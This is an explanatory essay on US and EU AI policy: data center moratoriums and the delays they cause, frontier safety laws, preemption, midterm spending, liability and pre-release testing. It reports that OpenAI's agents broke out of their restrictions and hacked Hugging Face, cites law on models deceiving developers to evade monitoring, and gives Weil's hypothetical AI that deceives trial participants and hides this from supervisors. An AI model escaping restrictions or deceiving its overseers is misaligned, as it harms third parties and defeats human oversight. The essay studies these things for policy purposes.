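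The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, which would make it harder for companies to move abroad. It would not close existing data centers. The House version had nine cosponsors in June. PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* described the bill in March as unlikely to advance in either chamber. It will lapse in January 2027 if it doesn't pass. Democrats will then control both chambers, but only 23% of the congressional Democrats whose victories Data Center Watch had recorded by 4 November supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government.

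### From a blocked site to a weaker model

For a local refusal to weaken a frontier model, several things have to happen.

1. The refusal stops or delays a data center that someone would otherwise have built.
2. The company can't find a replacement site in time.
3. Its stock of working chips is smaller as a result. If chips are scarcer than buildings, it can put the same chips somewhere else. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, say the shortage could indeed move to chips.
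4. The developer cuts training or research, and not only the capacity it uses to serve customers.
5. Better methods don't make up for the missing computing power.

The fourth step matters because data centers do two kinds of work. Training a frontier model requires a huge number of closely connected chips, usually on one campus or a few linked ones. Everyday use, such as answering customers' questions, can be spread across many smaller centers, so a 25-megawatt limit is a bigger obstacle to training than to everyday use. But the developer decides how to divide its capacity, and in a race it may make customers wait so that its next model arrives on time.

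Companies can also get around a refusal in several ways. They can build in another state, as long as enough states remain open. They can go abroad, although *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that many jurisdictions worldwide have moratoriums too. When Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, developers built heavily just across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Companies can also replace old chips at an existing site with newer ones that do more computing with the same electricity.

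### A worked example

Suppose a developer's computing capacity would double in a year, from 1 to 2, and moratoriums remove 45% of the addition. This is a severe assumption, because Thomas's similar figure of 41% is the share of planned capacity that governors *could* pause, and a paused project may still be built.

Capacity after a year is 1.55 instead of 2. If it normally doubles every year, the developer is behind by

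log₂(2 ÷ 1.55) ≈ 0.37 years,

or about four and a half months. The result doesn't depend much on the growth rate. With capacity growing fourfold a year the delay would be 3.6 months, and with growth of 30% it would be five.

Suppose the developer plans to use half its capacity for training and research and half for customers. The table shows how the delay to training shrinks if some of the blocked capacity moves elsewhere without losing time, or if customers bear more of the shortage.

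| Assumption | Training capacity compared with the plan | Delay to training |
|---|---|---|
| All of the 45% is lost, and training and customers share the loss equally | 78% | 4.4 months |
| Half of the blocked capacity moves elsewhere | 89% | 2.1 months |
| Nothing moves, but training bears only a quarter of the loss | 89% | 2.1 months |
| Half moves, and training bears a quarter of the remaining loss | 94% | 1 month |
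| Pauses delay only 11% of the capacity they cover, as with local moratoriums (2.3 out of 21 gigawatts) | 98% | 13 days |
| Customers bear the whole loss | 100% | None |

In the last case, the developer's capacity to serve customers would grow by only 10% over the year instead of doubling. That would cost it a lot of revenue, which it needs to pay for later models. A developer could protect training completely for a few months, but probably not for several years.

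Better algorithms shorten the delay further. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. If computing capacity also doubles, the combined improvement is sixfold, and a developer whose capacity grows 1.55-fold instead of doubling is about 1.7 months behind (ln(2 ÷ 1.55) ÷ ln 6 ≈ 0.14 years). This assumes that research on algorithms continues at full speed, but researchers need computing power for experiments, so the true delay would lie between 1.7 and 4.4 months.

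The delay grows if the restrictions last. Losing 45% of the addition every year would put the developer about 13 months behind after three years, assuming no relocation and an equal split between training and customers. A permanent limit on construction could therefore cause a considerable delay, while a single pause of the kind most states are considering would cause little.

### Satisfying residents without slowing AI

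Many complaints about data centers can be resolved without changing AI development. The simplest solution is for companies to pay for the power and grid connections their data centers need. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved a rule requiring large new data centers served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This makes other customers less likely to have to pay for a data center's power lines if it closes early or never uses all the power it reserved.

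Developers have made similar promises. In January 2026, Microsoft said it would pay rates high enough to cover the full cost of powering its data centers, and Anthropic later promised to cover price increases that its data centers cause. Rowan, a smaller developer, told S&P Global that it was willing to pay in advance for some infrastructure. Barkin and colleagues say developers now offer credits towards household electricity bills. These promises are most useful when a regulator can enforce them, because households can't easily tell which data center raised their bills.

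Frontier developers can easily afford to pay more for electricity. A campus that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $526 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. Paying 50% more would add about $263 million a year, which is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars it costs to build and equip such a campus.

Some of these arrangements even speed up construction. PJM, for example, announced quicker connections for data centers that bring their own power generation, according to S&P Global. But a company that generates its own power may create a different grievance. Latitude Media reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the only off-grid data center built so far, came online in record time partly because it used dozens of unpermitted, highly polluting gas generators.

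States have long tried to protect households and attract data centers at the same time. Carbon Direct's *Data centers and their energy use* found that the data center bills state legislatures passed in 2025 mainly concerned tax incentives and protection for electricity customers. Legislators proposed many bills on water and environmental risks but enacted few.

Conditions like these probably won't satisfy everyone. Some people don't want a huge industrial building near their home on any terms, and others distrust AI companies. Brookings suggests that people largely see data centers as the physical form of the companies behind them. But if lower bills and quieter fans win over a third of the opponents in a closely divided town, the council may well approve the project.

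Moving the site also settles the grievance for the people who complained. In either case, the developer still trains the same model.

### What a delay is worth

Sanders's office says the federal bill would slow AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Legislators, safety researchers and people who maintain critical software could all use more time. METR measured time horizons doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 4.4-month delay would mean that the best models on any given date could handle tasks less than half as long as they otherwise could.

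A shortage of data centers also slows several competitors at once. Sanders's office notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei have said they would support slowing down if others did too. A shared shortage comes closer to meeting that condition than a pause by one company. The slowdown is still uneven, because developers whose data centers are already built are slowed least, and foreign competitors may not be slowed at all.

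The case against relying on delay is that delay alone doesn't make a model safer. Refusing a building permit doesn't require anyone to test the model, protect its weights or monitor its internal use. The delay reduces risk only if someone uses the extra time to make progress on safety. Otherwise, it only postpones the same risk. Suppose, to use an invented number, that a year of safety work would cut the risk from the next frontier model by a fifth. A delay of 4.4 months would then cut it by about 8%, and a delay of 13 days by less than 1%.

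A shortage of computing power could also make safety work harder. A company that is short of chips will be more tempted to skip monitoring that uses a lot of computing power, and safety researchers need chips for their experiments too. When the pauses end, developers could combine the new capacity with better algorithms found in the meantime, and progress might briefly be faster than before.

Brookings argues that moratoriums are no substitute for oversight, and warns that longer-term bans could threaten the digital economy if legislators draft them too broadly. That is a good reason not to rely on moratoriums alone, but it doesn't show that delay is worthless. Even a few months would be valuable if regulators are likely to use the time. Otherwise, rules on developers should come first.

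The biggest weakness of opposition to data centers as a protection against catastrophe may be that it would slow AI development too late. Barkin and colleagues consider the capacity due in 2027 largely locked in, so most of any slowdown would come in 2028 or later. If AI research is already accelerating, as METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests, some of the most dangerous models may be trained on machines that are already running or under construction.

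## Frontier safety laws and the backlash

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws aimed at frontier models, which shows that legislators can act on harms that haven't happened yet. These laws came mostly from the work of safety groups and officials, with little influence from public anger. Anger has mattered more since then, by helping to stop Congress from overriding the state laws.

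### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came close to making California the first state to regulate frontier models directly. According to *SB 53* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), a briefing for California legislators, the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, include a means of shutting a model down, and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

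Polls suggested that most Californians liked the idea, but few were demanding it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and eight of the state's members of Congress opposed the bill. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) calls the members' intervention unusual. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that rules had to rest on empirical evidence. That month he signed 17 other AI bills, several of them about deepfakes.

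That contrast fits the claim that backlash produces rules on visible harms and little else. But the veto also led to a successor bill. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose how they manage risks and that the state verify those disclosures. A month later, Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to include both measures, according to the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

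### SB 53 and the incident it missed

The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. Supporters listed in the Senate briefing include AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research, as well as unions, Common Sense Media and a children's law institute. So groups that represent everyday grievances backed the bill, although adding a name to a list takes little effort. Trade associations opposed it, while Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed.

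The bill put little burden on developers. Its sponsors told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

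The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic has recently spent on computing every 15 minutes.

SB 53 failed an early test. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho. That threshold is set in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which counts losing control of a model, or the theft of its weights, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

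This is a serious flaw in a law whose main purpose is to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to learn about AI risks before writing firmer rules. It recommends that California make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Near misses are the best source of such information, because people can learn from them before anyone dies.

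The same report shows how small the circle of people behind these laws is. One contributor co-led Newsom's expert group and now works at Anthropic. Another has joined the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

### New York's narrower version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the industry then campaigned to defeat it before the governor could sign it, as Transformer's *We’re all behind The Curve* noted. The bill banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

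Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. She objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments of March 2026 copied most of California's SB 53. They dropped the audit and the ban on release, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

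New York's law kept two advantages. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office inside the state's financial regulator can add reporting and publication requirements without another vote in the legislature. The law doesn't take effect until January 2027.

### The EU's rules

Popular anger played an even smaller part in Europe. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. National governments and the European Parliament added them, partly in response to ChatGPT. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with self-regulation, partly to protect their own start-ups. A compromise reserved the strictest duties for models with "systemic risk".

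The law presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. But the duties depend on a company putting the model on the EU market, so they largely don't cover models that a developer keeps for its own research.

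### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the most ambitious of the four measures, is still a bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The bill would place more duties on developers as they grow.

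- Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to report loss of control or theft of weights within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have qualified, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control".
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a safety plan that met federal minimum requirements. An outside auditor would check every year that the company followed it.
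- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, a government-licensed organisation would also judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, at least every six months. This would cover internal use.
- The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would last up to 45 days, and later ones up to 90 days at a time.

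The bill has weaknesses. A secretive company with almost no revenue would avoid the audits no matter how much it spent. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

The standard for "good enough" is also debatable because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing ten million people, an expected toll of 100 deaths. If its medical uses would save 200 lives, the bill seems to allow it. Many people would want a wider margin for a disaster on that scale.

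The table compares the main provisions.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Presumed over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market | Two tiers, by revenue and AI spending |
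| Testing | Under the company's own plan | Under the company's own plan | Required by law | Under a plan that meets federal minimums |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
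| Internal use | Risk summaries every three months | Risk summaries every three months | Mostly outside the law | Risk summaries, outside review and possible suspension |

The bill's sponsors initially addressed a popular grievance. Mollenkamp reported in June that their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, covered AI's effects on workers as well as model safety. The July bill left workers out, which made it easier to read and perhaps easier to pass, but gave voters who worry about their jobs less reason to care about it.

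### The fight over preemption

Congress can override state frontier laws at any time. SB 53 includes a clause saying it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz made the ban a condition of federal broadband money so that it could go into a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was worried about children and musicians whose voices AI can copy. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that spared state laws protecting either group, if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child safety groups objected that a company could call almost any real duty a burden. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and helped sponsor an amendment to delete the ban, which the Senate adopted by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July.

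The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for the deletion once he had lost. Child safety was also only one of the objections, and 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had defended the states' right to make their own rules. But child safety gave senators from both parties a reason to vote against the technology industry that they could easily explain to their voters.

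Few people in that debate were thinking about frontier models, but the vote left California free to pass SB 53 less than three months later, and New York free to pass the RAISE Act. The freeze was so broad that parents, musicians and safety researchers all stood to lose from it. As a result, people angry about chatbots and voice clones protected frontier safety laws too, though most of them had never heard of those laws.

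President Trump's executive order of December 2025 started to separate these groups. It directs officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, with exceptions for laws on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI, but not for laws on frontier safety. The order also creates a task force to sue states and directs the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that may unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of disclosure duties.

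The exemptions limit only what officials may propose to Congress, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law. But an executive order can't cancel a state law without action by Congress or a court. National Law Review reports that Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after Trump signed the order. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation that again focused on preempting state rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*.

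The FRONTIER Act would take the separation further by stopping states from imposing new duties on AI developers on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law as examples of the laws this clause targets. The June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, but the July text sets no end date. It also sets no start date, so preemption would presumably begin at once, while developers would have at least a year to publish their first federal safety plans.

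In return, Congress would replace fairly weak state duties with stronger federal ones. The trade could reduce catastrophic risk if the federal government enforces the new duties. States could no longer make up for a federal regulator that did nothing, although their attorneys general could sue under the federal law.

Under an exception in the bill, states could still pass laws that protect minors from AI. Unlike the exception for consumer protection, this one doesn't forbid duties on how developers train and test models. A state could apparently require a developer to test whether its model encourages self-harm over long conversations, but not to have an outsider check whether the model could help cause a catastrophe.

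Supporters of frontier laws disagree about whether to accept such a bargain. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* warns that safety advocates who agreed to preemption would desert the wider coalition against AI companies and struggle to find allies in later fights. It also argues that a deal may be impossible, because everyone accepts an exemption for child safety but each further exemption that Democrats want would lose Republican votes. The warning about allies seems right for bargains of this kind in general, but waiting for a perfect coalition could delay any federal limit on internal use for years.

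### Campaign money in the midterms

AI-focused groups spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million of this, and industry groups spent $27.9 million. The industry's main network, Leading the Future, had received $75 million from just two venture capitalists and the family of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so it may have plenty left for future campaigns. The money for regulation wasn't all grassroots either, as Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, one of the groups on that side.

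The industry's groups did badly. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the groups changed tactics before the election because of the backlash in both parties. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the groups' biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, failed and that most of the Republicans they backed lost. Two groups that Gage calls populist, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, together opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost.

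It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI, because Democrats won almost everywhere. If the 11 targets were mostly Republicans in close races, many would have lost without any AI money. The table shows how likely a perfect record would be if the spending had no effect and each race were independent.

| Chance that each target would lose anyway | All 6 of Tomorrow Together's targets lose | All 11 targets lose |
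|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 26% | 9% |
| 90% | 53% | 31% |

A result of 11 out of 11 would be remarkable in an ordinary year, but it could easily be luck in a year when such candidates usually lost. A national swing moves every race in the same direction, which made this result more likely than the table suggests. A fairer test would compare the groups' candidates with similar candidates in similar places who got no AI money.

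Even people who welcomed the congressional results are cautious about attributing them to AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, write that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the results, since more voters cited issues such as corruption and the cost of living. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes more influence to AI, but through anger about data centers. The winners also talked mostly about data centers and big technology companies. In a speech collected in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026), Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, told supporters, "I do not work for data centers." None of them has promised voters much about testing frontier models.

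### What the next Congress might pass

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, nevertheless expects a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027. The stronger law would require developers to test their most powerful models and get them approved, set strict safety standards, and override fewer state laws. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Hashim also thinks members of Congress now have less reason to fear the industry's campaign money, and that AI companies will soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president in 2029.

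Voters angry about grocery prices may have elected a Congress that regulates frontier models, even if AI was not the deciding issue.

But Democrats don't agree on AI. Before the election, Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* described a party caught between members who favour light regulation and an increasingly uneasy public. Saunders's *AIPolitics 18* discusses a paper from the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology group, which argues that hostility to the industry has already lost Democrats working-class votes. Other Democrats want a moratorium on data centers, and might hold up a bill that offered only testing.

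The president is a bigger obstacle. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Even on Hashim's highest estimate of 261 House seats, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks the defeat could persuade Trump to sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier, but says nothing about Trump is certain. Time may also be short. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht sees the best opportunity for AI legislation between the midterms and the presidential primaries.

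*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several frontier AI bills that California legislators introduced on 7 December. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. SB 27 would limit how much computing power developers may use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and make developers wait before using a new model for AI research. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that lawmakers also want independent auditors stationed inside the companies.

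The FRONTIER Act as introduced would probably block the auditors, because it reserves outside audits for the federal government. It might not block SB 27's limits on computing power, even though they are much stricter, because they don't concern disclosure, audits or incident reports.

AB 1 is also the best evidence that anger about everyday harms can lead to frontier rules. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also wrote AB 1064, the bill on children's companion chatbots that Newsom vetoed in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit powerful models for government testing before release. The two senators are also behind the GUARD Act on chatbots, but they introduced the testing bill first, so the chatbot campaign can't have caused it. These legislators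 may simply distrust AI companies on every subject.

### Anthropic's proposals and what voters want

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill for Congress that Anthropic had been circulating. Under it, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the commerce secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates complained, Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

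A month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that went much further. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. SB 27 contains a similar delay.

Some of this matches public opinion, since large majorities tell pollsters they want independent safety standards and slower development. But a delay of 60 to 90 days is a fairly small slowdown, since METR found that models' time horizons double in about 110 days. Amodei also opposes a general pause, while a sizeable minority of Americans want one until someone can evaluate the systems' safety.

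The proposals do nothing about electricity bills, fake nudes or lost jobs. A frontier safety law doesn't have to, but a voter who wants lower bills then has no particular reason to call a senator about evaluators inside Anthropic. Critics can also present the plan as one rich company writing rules for its competitors, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has already called it "regulatory capture".

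## Policies that serve both concerns

Some policies could address an everyday complaint about AI and also reduce catastrophic risk. The main candidates are liability for harm, testing before release, incident reporting and conditions on data center permits. Most work much better for one purpose than the other.

### Making developers pay

Liability for harm caused by AI appeals to both parents and safety advocates. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products so that people could sue over the harm they cause. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. The same law could apply to a model that helped someone shut down a power grid. Foreign developers would have to name a US agent to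 receive lawsuits or stay out of the American market, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

Courts can hold a company liable under two main standards. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes it pay however careful it was, just as the owner of a tiger must pay if the animal bites a neighbour. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a negligence case examines only some of a defendant's choices. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. In an AI case, it would ask whether the developer ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have released such a powerful model at all.

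Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI. Ryan Calo, another law professor, doubts that courts will do so if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Each incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Calo says that proving a break-in was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

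In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth.

The hacking incidents of 2026 prompted more bills. One from Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley planned to cover reckless design and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill might not apply to a developer that was merely careless. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability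 proposal*). That matters for catastrophic risk because most victims of a blackout or a pandemic would not be the developer's customers.

The Trump administration favors liability for a different reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and it is unsettled whether an agent's developer or its user should pay damages.

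### Why a developer can't pay for a catastrophe

Even a perfect liability law would not fully deter a company that is "judgment proof", meaning that it can't pay everything it owes. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to fear a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

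In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of the care a company takes, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, *h* is the harm and *y* is the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A strictly liable company that cares only about its average outcome minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. If *y* is much smaller than *h*, the company takes too little care and may also go ahead with an activity it should have avoided.

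Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm.

- The expected harm is $10 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion.
- The developer's expected payment is $500 billion ÷ 1,000 = $0.5 billion.

The developer bears 5% of the risk it creates, and probably less, because much of a company's value is in its shares, whose price would collapse before the victims could collect damages.

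Suppose a safety measure costs $400 million and halves the risk, and society would gain $5 billion from it. Under strict liability, the developer wouldn't buy the measure, because it would save only $250 million in expected payments. Under negligence, if courts treated the measure as reasonable care, the developer would buy it to avoid all liability, which would save $500 million. Shavell shows that negligence generally creates a stronger incentive than strict liability for companies with too few assets to cover the harm they might cause.

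That advantage depends on courts knowing what counts as reasonable care, which nobody has settled for frontier AI. It also disappears quickly as the measure's cost rises. If the measure cost $2 billion, it would still be well worth it for society, but the developer would skip it under either rule.

Governments could require developers to buy insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that this produces the right level of care if insurers can see how careful a company is. If they can't, it can make the company less careful, because its own money is no longer at stake. Governments could instead require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell warns that either requirement may shut out companies with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate.

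Insurers would therefore need good test results, and they could cover only a small part of a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats losses of about $20 billion as feasible for insurers to cover fully or mostly. That is 0.2% of the harm in the example.

Following a precedent from the nuclear industry, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making frontier AI developers strictly and exclusively liable for critical accidents, up to a cap that keeps the risk insurable. Weil objects that a cap better suits a law meant to compensate victims than one meant to prevent disasters. The nuclear comparison is also limited because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, while nobody knows how to do the same for arbitrarily capable AI.

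### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages when a model causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, deceives people into taking part and hides the deception from its supervisors. If 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, ordinary damages come to $10 million. Suppose the court also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

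A developer is more likely to be able to afford such awards if near misses are common. If courts punish *k* near misses for every catastrophe, each award must equal the catastrophic harm divided by *k* for the developer to bear the full risk. The table shows the award sizes for the $10 trillion example.

| Punished near misses per catastrophe | Award for each | Could a $500 billion developer pay? |
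|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | Yes |
| 100 | $100 billion | Yes, with a fifth of its value |
| 20 | $500 billion | Only with everything it has |
| 10 | $1 trillion | No |

Weil accepts that the scheme fails if warning shots are rare. The problem is worse because only those that end in a successful lawsuit count. The break-in at Hugging Face was about as clear a warning as anyone could expect, but the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, decided not to sue for now. Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping* notes that the next harmful agent may not come from a large company that a victim can identify.

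Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. They normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would satisfy the Constitution. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary damages. A legislature could drop the need for malice, but it couldn't simply overrule the Court on what the Constitution allows.

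*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that small harms closely linked to catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and that the penalties would be a noisy signal of what a developer should fix. It proposes instead that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. Developers would pay this premium before anything went wrong, but it would depend on the same disputed estimates. Weil replies to critics of those estimates that every safety policy needs them, and that a jury at least has a real failure to study.

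More worryingly, developers might learn to prevent the small failures without reducing the large risk. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online discussion of the proposal, acknowledges this and suggests basing the damages on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That seems right in principle, but the jury would have to estimate another number.

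### One approval process for two dangers

A government could require developers to pass tests for both children's safety and dangerous capabilities before they release a model, perhaps through a shared process.

1. The developer gives testers two versions of the model: the product as a teenager would use it, and a version that refuses nothing.
2. Testers hold conversations of several hundred messages with the product. They check whether it encourages self-harm, flatters the user or gradually drops its safeguards, including those on weapons.
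3. They use the unrestricted version to measure what the model can do, such as finding software flaws or planning a pathogen experiment.
4. The regulator approves the release, sets conditions or refuses.

The second step serves both purposes, and the same secure computers, record-keeping and staff could support the whole process. Expertise is harder to share, because a specialist in adolescent suicide can't judge advice on growing a virus. A law that required only "safety testing" might therefore leave an agency with experts in one kind of harm and no way to test for the other.

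A bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes fairly close to a combined process. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call, these range from loss of control to "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". No laboratory test can show that a model will damage the labor market, so assessing that risk would presumably rely on forecasts. Another bill, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, would require secure testing of advanced models before deployment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

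A test tied to a model's release comes too late to cover the developer's internal use before then. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has this weakness because it defines deployment narrowly.

Drug regulation suggests a remedy. An American company normally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first tests a new drug on people, long before it can sell the drug. Under an equivalent rule, an AI company would need clearance before giving a new model access to the company's code or research computers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, recommended at a Senate hearing that Congress require evaluations during development and internal use. Hobbhahn also wanted developers to preserve their agents' written reasoning.

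Internal models change constantly, so clearing every version would be impractical. A law could require clearance only after a large jump in capability or when a model gets new access. Developers would then have some incentive to split a large jump into many small ones, so the threshold would need to apply to their combined total.

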